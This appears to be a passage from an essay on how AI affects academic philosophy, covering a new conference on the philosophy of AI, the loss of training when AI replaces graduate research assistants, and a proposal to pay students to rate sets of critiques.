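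Seth Lazar, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, is launching an annual conference and volume on the philosophy of AI and computing, partly because philosophers who work on AI have mostly had to figure things out alone (Weinberg 2026, in *New*). This is a cheaper way to help people already in the field. Lazar thinks the conference matters especially now that AI can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning write one at the first attempt. People at a conference can question each other, and a speaker who doesn't understand a paper will struggle to defend it. But a conference can't teach a beginner much in two or three days.

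### The junior work that AI replaces

Kaufman complains that AI takes paid work from graduate students. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, Michel Xhignesse points out that they also lose training, since professors give work to research assistants partly so that the assistants can learn how it is done. His example is turning incomplete references like "Chomsky 1996" into a proper list of works cited, a tedious job that often goes unacknowledged.

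That job probably teaches little, and few people would miss it if they still had the income. Other junior work teaches a great deal. An assistant who checks whether a quoted philosopher held a certain view has to read the surrounding pages, and one who summarises a debate has to decide which replies matter. People also learn by teaching. For 20 years the Socrates Project at the University of Toronto has hired senior undergraduates to lead weekly philosophy tutorials. In an article that Weinberg links to, someone says that being responsible for other people's learning means "you better know it at a higher level yourself".

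Each professor who replaces an assistant with AI saves money and time, but the whole profession suffers years later, when fewer people are able to supervise the AI. If Strohmaier is right that AI systems will drive a large share of research, that shortage will come just as more criticism is needed. Funders could require that grants for AI-assisted philosophy include paid time for junior critics, since asking professors to hire assistants out of goodwill is unlikely to be enough.

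Students can already do useful work, such as helping to rate a set of deceptively similar critiques, which would take 500 hours and, at $25 an hour, cost $12,500 in raters' pay. Two of the three raters for each pair could be students, who would first rate it alone and then discuss their disagreements with an experienced philosopher. The same money would then pay for a set of test arguments, a year of part-time work and a good deal of training. The students' first ratings shouldn't count as expert ratings, but they would be worth keeping because they would show which bad arguments fool people who are still learning.
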